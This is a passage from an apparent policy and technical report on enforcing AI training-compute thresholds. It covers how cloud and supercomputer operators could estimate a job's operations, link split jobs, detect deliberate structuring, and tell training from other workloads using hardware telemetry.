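In what Heim and colleagues call "theoretical" compute accounting, a job's compute is calculated from the hardware and time allocated to it. "Empirical" accounting uses measurements from the running hardware, such as processor activity, traffic between a chip and its memory, or power draw. These measurements aren't available when the platform screens a submitted job, but the platform can use them to correct the project's record before its next job.

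Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters for operations, and Pedersen and colleagues show how an operator could estimate a chip's utilisation from its built-in readings without changing the customer's program. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working by the clock's speed as a fraction of its maximum. If the units work in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at 75% of its maximum, utilisation is about 30%.

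Across the 608 production jobs, this method gave an average of 25.0%, compared with 25.1% from the training software's count. For individual jobs, the two figures differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. They were closer for large jobs, which matter most for a threshold, with an average difference below five points in every group with 768 chips or more.

Some of the largest differences came from mistakes in the training software. For one 288-chip job, the software reported 54% utilisation, while the chip readings showed 26%. The software used sizes for parts of the model that were far too large, and overcounted the operations about threefold. Developers can therefore report a badly wrong total without meaning to deceive. An independent measurement would be valuable because Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report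 themselves.

The main weakness of this method for threshold enforcement is that it measures a share of the peak, which depends on the number format. A reading of 25% on an H100 means about 247 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic but 495 × 10^12 in 8-bit. The two readings do not show which format the program uses. Nvidia's detailed profiling tools can count operations by format, but they slow the program down, and users must run them on their own jobs. The operator would probably have to ask the customer which format the job uses.

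The operator also has to choose the right measurement. The standard "GPU utilisation" figure shows only whether the chip is doing anything. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that it can show 100% when a program uses just one of an A100's 108 processor blocks.

Even an accurate count can differ from the legal total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Chip counters include this repeated work, but the Commission says developers need not count it. Heim and colleagues treat empirical measurements as an upper bound because an operator cannot know whether every operation contributed to a particular training run.

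The Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate to within 30%. An operator that has good measurements and knows the number format might come close to this, but one that has only the job request cannot, because utilisation varies too much between jobs.

### Checking a declaration against the record

If the customer declares the model's size and the amount of training data, the operator can calculate the total in a second way. For many large language models, the Commission approximates it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Beam's developers count only the active ones.

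Suppose a customer declares a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training it would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation, the run needs 6.7 million H100-hours, or about 28 of the 10,000-chip jobs. If the customer asks for 60 jobs, either the run will have a utilisation of about 19% or the customer is planning more computation than it declared. Both are plausible, and the chip readings from the first few jobs would help the operator tell which is true.

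Projects normally need some extra time, and Clark suggests multiplying the calculated chip-hours by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures. If an operator questioned every project that exceeded its declared hours by a few per cent, it would find that broken hardware caused most of the overruns.

### Choosing between the ceiling and the estimate

A ceiling based on the fastest number format never undercounts, so a project whose total ceiling is below the threshold cannot have crossed it on that platform, and the operator does not need to ask about its utilisation. However, this ceiling produces many false alarms. At the earlier example's review level of 10^24 FLOP, the 8-bit ceiling would flag a customer that kept 16 H100s busy for a year, while the 40% estimate, based on 16-bit arithmetic, would flag a customer with 80. Even the customer with 80 could not have performed 10^25 operations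 in that time.

The estimate produces fewer false alarms but can miss a program that crosses the threshold. If a program runs at 50% utilisation and the operator assumes 40%, the operator will record 8 × 10^24 operations when the true total is 10^25. If the program runs at 40% of the 8-bit peak and the operator assumes 16-bit arithmetic, the operator will record only 5 × 10^24 for the same true total.

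For any one type of chip, the ceiling is a constant multiple of the estimate, so the operator can make the estimate as safe as the ceiling by setting a lower review level. An H100's 8-bit peak is five times the rate that the 40% estimate assumes. If the operator reviews projects when their estimated total reaches a fifth of the threshold, no run on its H100s can cross the threshold before review. A GB200's 4-bit peak is ten times the estimated rate, so the review level has to be a tenth of the threshold. A review level of 10^24 for the EU threshold is therefore about right for GB200s and stricter than necessary for H100s, provided that the developer does all its training on the one platform.

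A platform can tolerate many false alarms if it only asks flagged customers for a declaration. But it should not reject a job just because the job's maximum possible computation exceeds the threshold, since that maximum may be ten times the actual computation.

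## How can a large training run be found when each of its jobs is small?

Developers normally submit a large training run to a batch cluster as dozens or hundreds of jobs, even when they have nothing to hide. To compare the run with a compute threshold, the operator has to work out which jobs belong together and add up their compute.

### Why one run becomes many jobs

Time limits are one reason a large training run is split into many jobs. *Apertus* (2025) describes training an open language model on Alps, a Swiss national supercomputer. The team set up a separate Slurm partition (a group of servers with its own queue) for its largest jobs and extended the time limit to 48 hours. Even then, a run that lasts weeks needs a new job at least every two days.

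Runs are also broken up to make room for other users of the machine. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, for the next version of the model, the team had a reservation that grew from about 150 servers to 600. When other projects needed Alps, the team trained at night and on weekends, on a schedule that changed at short notice. The reservation covered training two models and related work, including preparing for later training stages. An operator would therefore have counted too much compute if it treated the whole reservation as one run, but would have seen a series of small runs if it looked at each night separately.

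Each new job resumes from the last save, or checkpoint. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the complete training state: the model's weights, the internal values of the algorithm that adjusts them, and the seeds of the random number generators. Checkpoints also protect the run against broken hardware, because the GPUs in a large run work in step and one failed GPU can stop the whole job.

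Large training runs are interrupted often. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 78% of them to hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent, recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day in total with eight GPUs per server. Llama 3's daily rate was higher, at about 3.8 per 1,000 servers, but the newer job used about twice as many servers, so it was interrupted slightly more often.

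Some runs are interrupted less often. Training of TeleChat2, a Chinese language model, averaged four days between hardware failures, and its longest uninterrupted session lasted 12 days, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

An interruption does not always produce a new job, because the program can often restart on spare servers within the same reservation. The number of jobs therefore depends heavily on how the platform and the developer set up the run. A 54-day run like Llama 3's could appear as a single rental, as 27 jobs of 48 hours each, or as more than 400 jobs if every interruption led to a new submission.

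Some platforms could link these jobs with little effort. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on a 504-GPU cluster, concludes that a platform's software should track a run's checkpoints so that it can resume the run after a failure. An operator that offers this service has a record of which job continues which, except where customers manage their own restarts.

### A limit on single jobs

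A per-job limit set at the legal threshold would almost never stop a job. A job would need about 146,000 H100s to perform 10^25 operations within 48 hours at 40% utilisation, and nearly 1.5 million to perform 10^26.

A limit on the maximum computation each job could perform would be triggered by fewer chips if they were newer. About 5,800 GB200s could in theory reach 10^25 operations in 48 hours. But most of the jobs the limit stopped would actually perform far fewer operations than the threshold.

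Long rentals are an exception, because the customer requests all the compute at once. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 90 days could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. A check on single requests could catch this rental under the EU threshold, which it exceeds, but not under the higher American one. In other cases, the operator has to add up the compute used by separate jobs.

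### Which jobs count towards one model

The thresholds apply to models, and one project can train several, so a project's total compute is not the legal total. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use. Any further training by the developer, or on the developer's behalf, adds to the model's total. The general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

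In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt scored.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
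|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Using a model to generate training data | Counts unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Training of an existing model that the developer builds on | Counts | Counts |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | Need not count | Not mentioned |
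| Training a larger model whose outputs the main model learns to imitate | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the researchers something | Need not count | Not mentioned |

A small amount of later training can take a model over a threshold if it is already close. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so two more one-day jobs on 10,000 H100s would take it over the EU threshold. The developer might submit those jobs months later, on a different platform, for a round of reinforcement learning that looks small compared with the original run.

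A scheduler cannot apply these rules from its own records. A job that generates text looks the same whether the text will become training data or go to paying customers. If it becomes training data, the EU rule depends on whether the developer makes the data public, which may happen after the job has ended. The rule counts all 100 samples if a developer generates 100 and keeps the best ten, but none of them if the whole experiment fails and the developer discards the results. Even the developer may not know which case applies when submitting the job.

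The operator also needs to know where a model came from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took 1.2 × 10^25 operations and is in the systemic-risk class. A company that used 4.1 × 10^24 operations to modify it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model, even though its own jobs totaled less than half the threshold. The FAQ notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

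California's law probably works differently here, because it is based on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use. A small company that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model would therefore not seem to become a frontier developer, even though the original training run counts towards the model's total.

The customer's declaration is therefore necessary. In the EU, the developer should already have the main figure for it, because the Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the number of operations and how they calculated it. If it is below, they should keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use. The customer could copy the estimate into its declaration and update it at each new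 stage of training.

### Structuring

A developer could try to avoid a threshold by dividing its work into jobs that each stay below the reporting level. This is called structuring, after the banking term for splitting a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. It is hard to recognise because honest runs also consist of many jobs, so the number of jobs is not evidence of intent.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that does not depend on intent. They build on the work of Heim and colleagues, of whom Fist is one. They consider three forms of structuring: a run divided into successive jobs, a run spread over jobs that work in parallel, and a training job that someone has disguised as other work. Their method rests on five assumptions:

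1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar readings without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using identifiers in place of names.
5. A developer wants to finish a frontier model in a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

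The fifth assumption sets the method's goal. Seferis and Fist accept that nobody can make hidden training impossible, and aim instead to slow it down until it takes at least three years, by which time other developers would have moved well ahead.

### Labelling each job

In the first part of the method, the provider gives every job one of three labels. It calculates the job's total operations from the hardware and duration, divides by the duration to get a rate, and measures the bandwidth between servers (how much data they can exchange per second). It then compares each figure with a cut-off: C for the total, R for the rate and B for the bandwidth.

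```
customer declares training               → training
total ≥ C and rate ≥ R and bandwidth ≥ B → training
at least one figure reaches its cut-off  → potentially training
no figure reaches its cut-off            → non-training
```

For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24, because a hidden run could consist of many smaller jobs. The cut-offs for rate and bandwidth don't need to be lowered too, since successive jobs add to the total without making the computation faster.

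They deliberately choose labels that produce false alarms. They also argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it. Extra traffic or calculations may make the job look unusual, but they can't reduce the computation that the training needs. This argument is convincing for the total amount of computation and its rate, but weaker for bandwidth, because the amount of data that servers must exchange depends on the training method. A job that stays below the bandwidth cut-off can still get the middle label because of its total or its rate, but a large physics simulation can get that label for the same reasons.

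### Adding up a customer's jobs

The second part of the method applies to a customer. The provider takes all the jobs that could be training, whether they are running now or waiting to run, and checks three kinds of combination:

- **Successive jobs.** The provider adds up jobs that follow one another.
- **Parallel jobs.** It adds up jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data, D.
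- **Both together.** It adds up groups of parallel jobs that follow one another and exchange data.

If any combination reaches the legal threshold in total operations, or reaches R in operations per second, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

The method as written examines every subset of the customer's jobs, and 30 jobs have about a billion subsets. But adding a job never lowers a total, so a provider only needs to find the largest total among jobs that don't overlap in time, which is a routine calculation.

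The earlier job of 10,000 H100s for 24 hours can perform at most 8.5 × 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision, just under the cut-off of 10^24. But its rate of 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s is far above any cut-off Seferis and Fist have in mind. Its bandwidth would probably be high too, since a training job of this size needs the fastest links available. The job is therefore "potentially training" unless the customer declares it as training.

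Even at peak speed, the customer's total passes 10^26 only with the 117th of these jobs, but the rate test marks the customer for inspection on the first day.

### What the rate limit means

Seferis and Fist want R to be low enough that nobody who stays below it can train a frontier model in less than three to four years. They do not give a figure, but it follows from the legal threshold:

```
10^26 FLOP in 3 years = 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s = about 1,070 H100s at peak
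10^26 FLOP in 4 years = 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s  = about 800 H100s at peak
```

If the provider assumed 40% utilisation, the same rates would correspond to about 2,000 to 2,700 H100s. Either way, relatively few customers run jobs of that size, and a provider could reasonably ask them what they are doing.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the limit falls to between 80 and 107 H100s at peak, or 10 to 14 servers. University groups and small companies use that many chips for ordinary research. Seferis and Fist defend a high rate of false alarms by arguing that only a few companies can pay for frontier training, but this argument doesn't work for a limit that a single research group can reach.

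The rate test also does not depend on how long a job lasts. A one-hour test run on 128 H100s exceeds the limit for the EU threshold, although at peak speed it performs less than one twenty-thousandth of 10^25 operations. Read literally, the method requires inspecting any customer who ever runs a single job above the limit. Adding up successive jobs catches no one else, because the rate of a sequence is an average of the rates of its jobs, so any sequence over the limit contains at least one job that is over the limit alone.

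A provider could detect a run split into small jobs by measuring each customer's rate of computation over a long period. If a customer wants to finish a run within 18 months, the provider can average their operations over any 18-month period. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the limit is then a total of 3.8 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations in any such period. A customer who stayed below it would need three to four years to reach the threshold.

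Short tests would no longer matter under this version. If use is counted at peak speed, the customer with 10,000 H100s would reach the limit after 44 to 59 days, well before the run could cross 10^26. Under the EU threshold, a customer with 500 H100s would face questions after three to four months of continuous use, whereas the original rule would flag it in the first hour. At 40% utilisation, the customer would by then have performed at most a fifth of 10^25 operations, so the right response would be to request a declaration.

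### How strong the case is

Seferis and Fist call detection "likely feasible" in their paper's title, but they support this by reasoning alone and did not test the method on a cluster or on past records. They point out that the public collections of labelled jobs are not representative of frontier training, so there was little to test it on. They give no numbers for B and D, the cut-offs for bandwidth and for data exchanged between jobs. Readers cannot tell from the paper how many innocent customers a provider would have to inspect.

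The reasoning is strongest for successive jobs from one known customer. The provider can add up the customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and the total is the same however the customer divides the work. Most of the difficulty starts when the customer spreads the work over several accounts or providers.

The second part of the method examines one customer at a time, so it can only add up jobs that the provider knows belong together. Providers need identity checks to make that link, and they need shared records when the jobs are spread across several providers. Seferis and Fist say that providers only partly share such records today. They consider the obstacle more political than technical, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*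 (2023), likewise says that providers would have to work with each other and with the government to limit evasion.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers also makes this look easier than it is, because it covers only companies that could host an entire frontier run. A company hosting one part of a divided run can be much smaller. Even a whole run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, and far more than ten companies can supply that. A record-sharing scheme for that threshold would have to include many of them.

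### Training with little communication

For parallel jobs, the method relies on the data they exchange. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups combine their results to keep the copies identical. Each exchange is about as large as the model, so developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

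The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training it on 8 trillion tokens in batches of 16.8 million, the batch size in *Apertus*, takes about 476,000 steps. At about 400 gigabytes per step, each copy would exchange roughly 190 million gigabytes over the whole run. Traffic on that scale between two supposedly separate customers would be easy to notice.

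Low-communication training reduces the communication between groups of chips by letting each group work alone for many steps before the groups combine their results. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments from 2023 and 2024 that cut communication by a factor of about 500 and achieved results similar to those of ordinary training. The models were small, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the experiments used four servers with eight H100s each.

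Seferis and Fist give three reasons why training with less traffic would not defeat their method. Even a thousandth of the normal traffic is a lot of data for a frontier model. The exchanges form a recognisable pattern because they happen at regular intervals. And when they wrote, nobody had shown that the technique works at the scale of the largest models.

Traffic volume is only limited evidence that jobs belong to the same training run. At a five-hundredth of the normal traffic, each copy of the 200-billion-parameter model would still exchange about 380,000 gigabytes. A provider that counted traffic between customers could detect this, but large customers also move large datasets and checkpoints for legitimate reasons. Regular exchanges between two particular jobs would be better evidence than volume alone. Seferis and Fist want D to be a few orders of magnitude below the traffic of normal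 training. Each improvement in low-communication training reduces that margin, and lowering D to restore it would link more unrelated jobs.

The argument from scale has weakened since those experiments. By early 2026, developers had used low-communication methods to train language models with tens of billions of parameters on machines at separate sites connected over the internet. The publicly known runs were still well below 10^25 operations, so they did not show that a frontier model could be trained this way. But the gap was much smaller than in 2024.

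Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if developers can divide a frontier run into parts that exchange almost no data. Developers might do this by training specialised parts of a model independently and joining them at the end, but researchers have tried this only on models far from the frontier. The problem would be worse if the parts could also be small, because each job might then fall below the cut-offs for total compute and compute rate as well.

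This failure matters less within a single account, because a provider can add up everything that one customer runs, whether or not the jobs exchange data. Low-communication training does not reduce that total. However, adding up all of a customer's jobs produces more false alarms. A company that trained a hundred unrelated models at 10^23 operations each would reach 10^25 in total, even though no single model came near the threshold.

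If a provider cannot connect the accounts running the jobs, it cannot add up their compute, and the traffic between the jobs may be the only sign that they belong together. For such cases, Seferis and Fist recommend that government institutes closely follow research on decentralised training. They add that progress in this research may make it necessary for hardware to certify what it has computed.

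## Can a platform tell AI training from other work?

A platform cannot tell what a job is for by counting its operations. Simulating the climate and training a language model can occupy the same number of chips for the same number of days, but a compute threshold applies only to the training. To tell them apart, a platform needs workload classification, which means deciding whether a job is, for example, training, inference or physics simulation.

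When a user submits a job, the platform has only the request, its own records and what the user says about the job. Once the job is running, the platform also has telemetry (routine hardware readings such as power draw, memory use and temperature). Telemetry is much better evidence, but it is available only after the platform has admitted the job.

### Clues in the request

A job's size is the most useful clue when a customer submits it. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who requests tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training. A platform can also ignore the vast majority of its jobs because they are too small to matter. But size does not separate training from inference, because serving a popular model also takes thousands of chips.

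An operator can also make predictions from past jobs. *MCBound* (Antici, Bartolini and colleagues, 2024) predicted whether each job on the supercomputer Fugaku would be compute-bound (limited by the speed of arithmetic) or memory-bound (mostly waiting for data from memory). The prediction used only information available when the job was submitted: the user's name, the job's name, the software environment, the number of processor cores and servers, and the requested clock speed.

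The training examples came from finished jobs. Each was labelled by dividing the number of operations it performed by the number of bytes it moved to and from memory. On Fugaku, a job with more than about 3.3 operations per byte is compute-bound, and the rest are memory-bound. A classifier trained to predict this label from the submission data was tested on more than 700,000 jobs from February 2024. It scored 0.90 on a measure that combines missed jobs and false alarms for both categories, where 1 is perfect. Given the mix of jobs on Fugaku, a classifier that always predicted "memory-bound" would score about 0.44.

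The prediction took about two milliseconds per job on a machine separate from Fugaku, while jobs waited three minutes on average to be scheduled. The method would therefore be fast enough for a platform to use for screening.

But the two categories are too broad to identify AI training. Training a large model is usually compute-bound, but so were 23% of the jobs on Fugaku. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that 19% of GPU jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, were compute-bound. Even a perfect prediction of which jobs are compute-bound would therefore leave about a fifth of all jobs as candidates. An operator could instead label its past jobs as AI training or not and use them to train a classifier, which Antici and colleagues did not attempt.

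Such a classifier would probably work well on routine jobs and badly on new ones. Fugaku's users often submit batches of identical jobs, so one day's jobs tend to resemble the previous day's. Antici and colleagues' classifier scored 0.90 when retrained every day and 0.86 when retrained every ten days. When Romero-Ugalde and colleagues predicted run times on Fugaku, the average error was 49 minutes for jobs that matched earlier ones and 88 minutes for all jobs together. On Eagle, the errors were 42 and 99 minutes.

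The first job of a frontier training run is likely to have no similar earlier jobs on the platform to compare it with. By the tenth job, the platform has plenty of history, but this helps only if it has found out what the earlier jobs were. Users also choose their own job names, so a name is evidence only if the user has no reason to mislead.

### What a declaration adds

The customer's declaration makes classification easier. If the customer declares a training run, the platform only needs to compare its size with the threshold. If the customer declares something else, the platform can test that claim, which is easier than identifying an unknown program.

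When a customer submits a job, the platform can check whether its declared purpose fits the customer's history. A declared ocean simulation is plausible from an oceanography group that has run the same software for years, and less plausible from a new company that has run only AI software. But this check will miss a false declaration that fits the customer's history. To detect that, the platform has to look at the job while it runs.

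### Why training leaves a signature

A training program repeats the same step many thousands of times. It passes a batch of data through the model to get predictions (the forward pass), works back through the model's layers to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then updates the weights. Inference uses only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input by its weights. In the backward pass, each layer does two multiplications of the same size, one to calculate the changes to its weights and one to calculate the error for the previous layer. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass about four, which gives the 6 in the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens.

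Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that monitors have a lasting advantage because training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and a developer cannot remove the difference without removing the backward pass, which training requires. The argument holds for energy per token, but an operator does not normally know how many tokens a job has processed. A chip that draws 600 watts could be training on some amount of text or running inference on about three times as much.

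A single measure of how a program uses the chip is also not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of AI models on an H100 without training them. In 35% of these, the ratio of operations to memory traffic was within the range they had measured for training. They therefore looked at how readings change over time.

Training repeats nearly identical steps, so power draw and chip activity tend to rise and fall at regular intervals. Network traffic follows the same rhythm because the chips combine their gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) after every step. If the model is too large for one chip, the chips also collect missing pieces of it from each other before calculating each layer. Inference activity is less even because it usually depends on when users send requests.

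Heim and colleagues list several readings that could help an operator recognise training:

| Reading | What it can show | Can an operator collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip activity over time | Training keeps chips steadily busy, while inference usually varies | Yes, but it is difficult if the customer controls all the software on the machine |
| Power draw over time | Training and inference may have different profiles | Yes, and some already do |
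| Traffic between servers | Large training runs need high bandwidth and exchange data in recognisable patterns | Yes, and some already do |
| Traffic to outside networks | A training run needs little of it | Yes, providers meter it and sometimes bill for it |
| Operations by number format | AI uses shorter formats than most scientific computing | Yes, but collecting it for individual customers is unusual |
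| Changes to the weights in memory | Training rewrites the weights, inference does not | Not currently |

### The MIT Supercloud experiments

For several years, the best-known evidence that classification works came from MIT Supercloud, a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published data from 3,430 labelled jobs and invited other researchers to classify them. The data included seven GPU measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use.

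In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) classified jobs with about 95% accuracy. They divided each job's full record into equal windows, calculated the average or variability of each reading in every window, and gave the results to standard classifiers.

That figure is weak evidence that a platform can tell AI training from other work, because every labelled job was AI training and the task was to tell 26 types of neural network apart. It is encouraging that seven coarse readings were enough to do this, but the experiment included no simulations or inference jobs that a classifier could have mistaken for training.

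The way Weiss and colleagues divided their data probably also raised the score. They treated each GPU's readings as a separate example, even though many jobs used several GPUs, so readings from one job could appear in both the data that trained the classifier and the data that tested it.

Heim and colleagues add three caveats. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were more uniform than they would be on a commercial platform. The experiments covered few types and sizes of hardware. An error rate of 5% may also be too high in practice if each false alarm leads to a report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues also mention other studies of supercomputer jobs with similar accuracy, some of which used only power draw.

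The experiments also suggest that a platform should not classify a job too early. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the best classifier was right 93% of the time with one minute of readings from the middle of each job, while the best result with the first minute was 83%. They suggest that many jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data. Weiss and colleagues used readings from the whole job, which a platform would have only after the job had finished, and left early classification for future work.

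### Nine readings, once a second

Screening depends on whether a monitor can tell that a GPU is training a model, rather than running inference or doing work unrelated to AI. The strongest published test of this is by Rahman and Tajdari, from June 2026.

They collected nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the server. Nvidia's standard management software provides all nine without measurably slowing the customer's program. By comparison, Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for a method that depends on detailed profiling. None of the nine readings exposes the customer's code, data or model weights.

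The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific calculations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised almost half of the training runs.

The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, variability and measures of how regularly the readings repeat. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classified each window. To keep the test fair, they never split windows from one run between the training and test data.

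The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of everything else as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost the same with windows of only five seconds. Detection of disguised training was weaker, at 43% to 87%, in the hardest cases that the classifier had not seen before.

An operator will constantly meet programs and chips that were not in the classifier's training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left one ordinary program at a time out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. When they left out one GPU model at a time, accuracy on ordinary work stayed above 99%. A classifier trained on only one GPU model did worse on others, especially when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-centre chip. A platform should therefore collect examples from a range of hardware,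 and providers could pool theirs.

These tests differ most from a real threshold case in scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in a single server, while a 100-day run at the EU threshold needs about 2,900. They expect larger runs to remain distinctive because training on many servers requires so much communication, and in their tests training on several GPUs was easier to recognise than training on one. This is a good reason for optimism, but it does not provide an error rate for a 3,000-chip job. The nine readings do not directly measure traffic between GPUs or between servers, so a platform that added network data might do better.

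The runs were also short, averaging under three minutes each, with all 1,404 taking about 65 hours in total. A real training run includes long start-up phases, pauses to save its state, tests of the unfinished model and restarts after hardware failures. Averaging over several hours would smooth out much of the resulting variation, but the experiment did not test this.

Rahman and Tajdari also acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of programs than they tested. For example, they did not test large-scale data processing or inference for many simultaneous users. Only 65 of their runs were scientific computing, and they do not report a separate false-positive rate for those.

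### Ten jobs in ten thousand

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare the jobs of interest are. Suppose that a platform runs 10,000 large jobs in a year and that 10 of them belong to training runs that matter for a compute threshold. If the classifier makes errors on whole jobs at the same rates as in the experiment, the result is:

```
true flags  = 10 × 0.989     = about 10
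false flags = 9,990 × 0.0306 = about 306
```

Only about 3% of the flags would be correct. In the experiment, 97% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training were training, but more than 60% of the runs in that experiment were training runs.

This calculation also assumes that none of the other 9,990 jobs trains a model. On a real platform, many would train small models, and the classifier would correctly label them as training. If 2,000 of them did, they would add nearly 2,000 flags for work far below any threshold. A classifier is therefore useful only when combined with a count of operations.

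The remedy is to filter jobs by size first and classify only those that remain. The table shows the effect if the filter removes other work but keeps all ten jobs that matter.

| Jobs left after the size filter | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no filter) | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 200 | 10 | 6 | 63% |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 89% |

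The filter has to use the total compute of linked jobs rather than the size of each job. Declarations further reduce the number of jobs the platform has to classify, because it doesn't need to classify a job that the customer has already declared as training.

The figures in the lower rows are probably too favourable, because the jobs that pass a size filter occupy thousands of chips for days and are more likely to resemble training than the short and small jobs it removes. If the false-positive rate among the 190 other jobs in the third row were 20% instead of 3.06%, there would be 38 false flags, and only about a fifth of all flags would be correct. A large platform could still handle 48 flags a year by contacting the customers.

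The classifier outputs a probability, so an operator can also choose how high that probability must be before flagging a job. A higher bar produces fewer false flags but more missed training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari expect a commercial provider to prefer a high bar, to avoid bothering legitimate customers, and a regulator searching for hidden training to prefer a low one.

An operator must also decide how to classify a whole job from its individual windows. A 48-hour job contains 5,760 windows of 30 seconds per chip. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 176 of these would look like training even if the job were a simulation. A platform that flagged a job after a single suspicious window would flag nearly every long job. It should instead look at the share of windows that resemble training over an hour or more. This filters out occasional errors, but a non-training job that resembles training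 throughout would still be flagged.

### Scientific jobs that resemble training

Rahman and Tajdari do not list the scientific programs their classifier mistook for training, but the features that make training recognisable suggest which programs could be mistaken for it.

Many simulations advance in equal time steps. In a model of the atmosphere or of moving molecules, each chip calculates its part of the system, exchanges results with other chips and starts the next step. A large simulation can repeat this cycle for days, with steady power draw and regular network traffic, much like a training run. But most such programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, which should help a classifier tell them from training.

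Programs that multiply large, dense matrices are harder to tell apart from AI training because they keep the chip's arithmetic units similarly busy. Such programs are common in quantum chemistry and materials science. The standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers also works this way and often occupies the whole machine, although the operator would know about that job in advance.

The programs most similar to AI training are probably those that fit a physical model to measurements. In seismic imaging, for example, a program simulates waves travelling through the ground, compares the result with recorded data, runs a second calculation backwards to work out how to adjust the model, and repeats. Some weather centres use a similar method to fit their forecast models to observations. The backward calculation serves the same mathematical purpose as the backward pass in AI training.

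Number format is the best way to rule out AI training for many of these jobs, because much scientific work needs 64-bit arithmetic. Heim and colleagues expect counts of operations by format to separate AI from most scientific computing. The nine readings Rahman and Tajdari used do not include these counts. The method would fail for scientific programs that use shorter formats to run faster.

Some scientific jobs are AI training. A weather centre may train a neural network on decades of observations, and a biology group may train one on protein structures. A classifier would be right to label these jobs as training, but the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. Telemetry cannot show whether a model legally counts as general-purpose, because the hardware does much the same work whether the data are sentences or air pressures. The platform has to rely on the declaration and,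 if necessary, on the review process for held jobs.

National supercomputers would have the most false alarms, because they run the most large simulations. They also have an advantage over commercial clouds, because researchers usually have to describe their project when they apply for computing time. A centre could clear a known simulation code once and then question the researchers only if the readings changed.

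### A second check while the job runs

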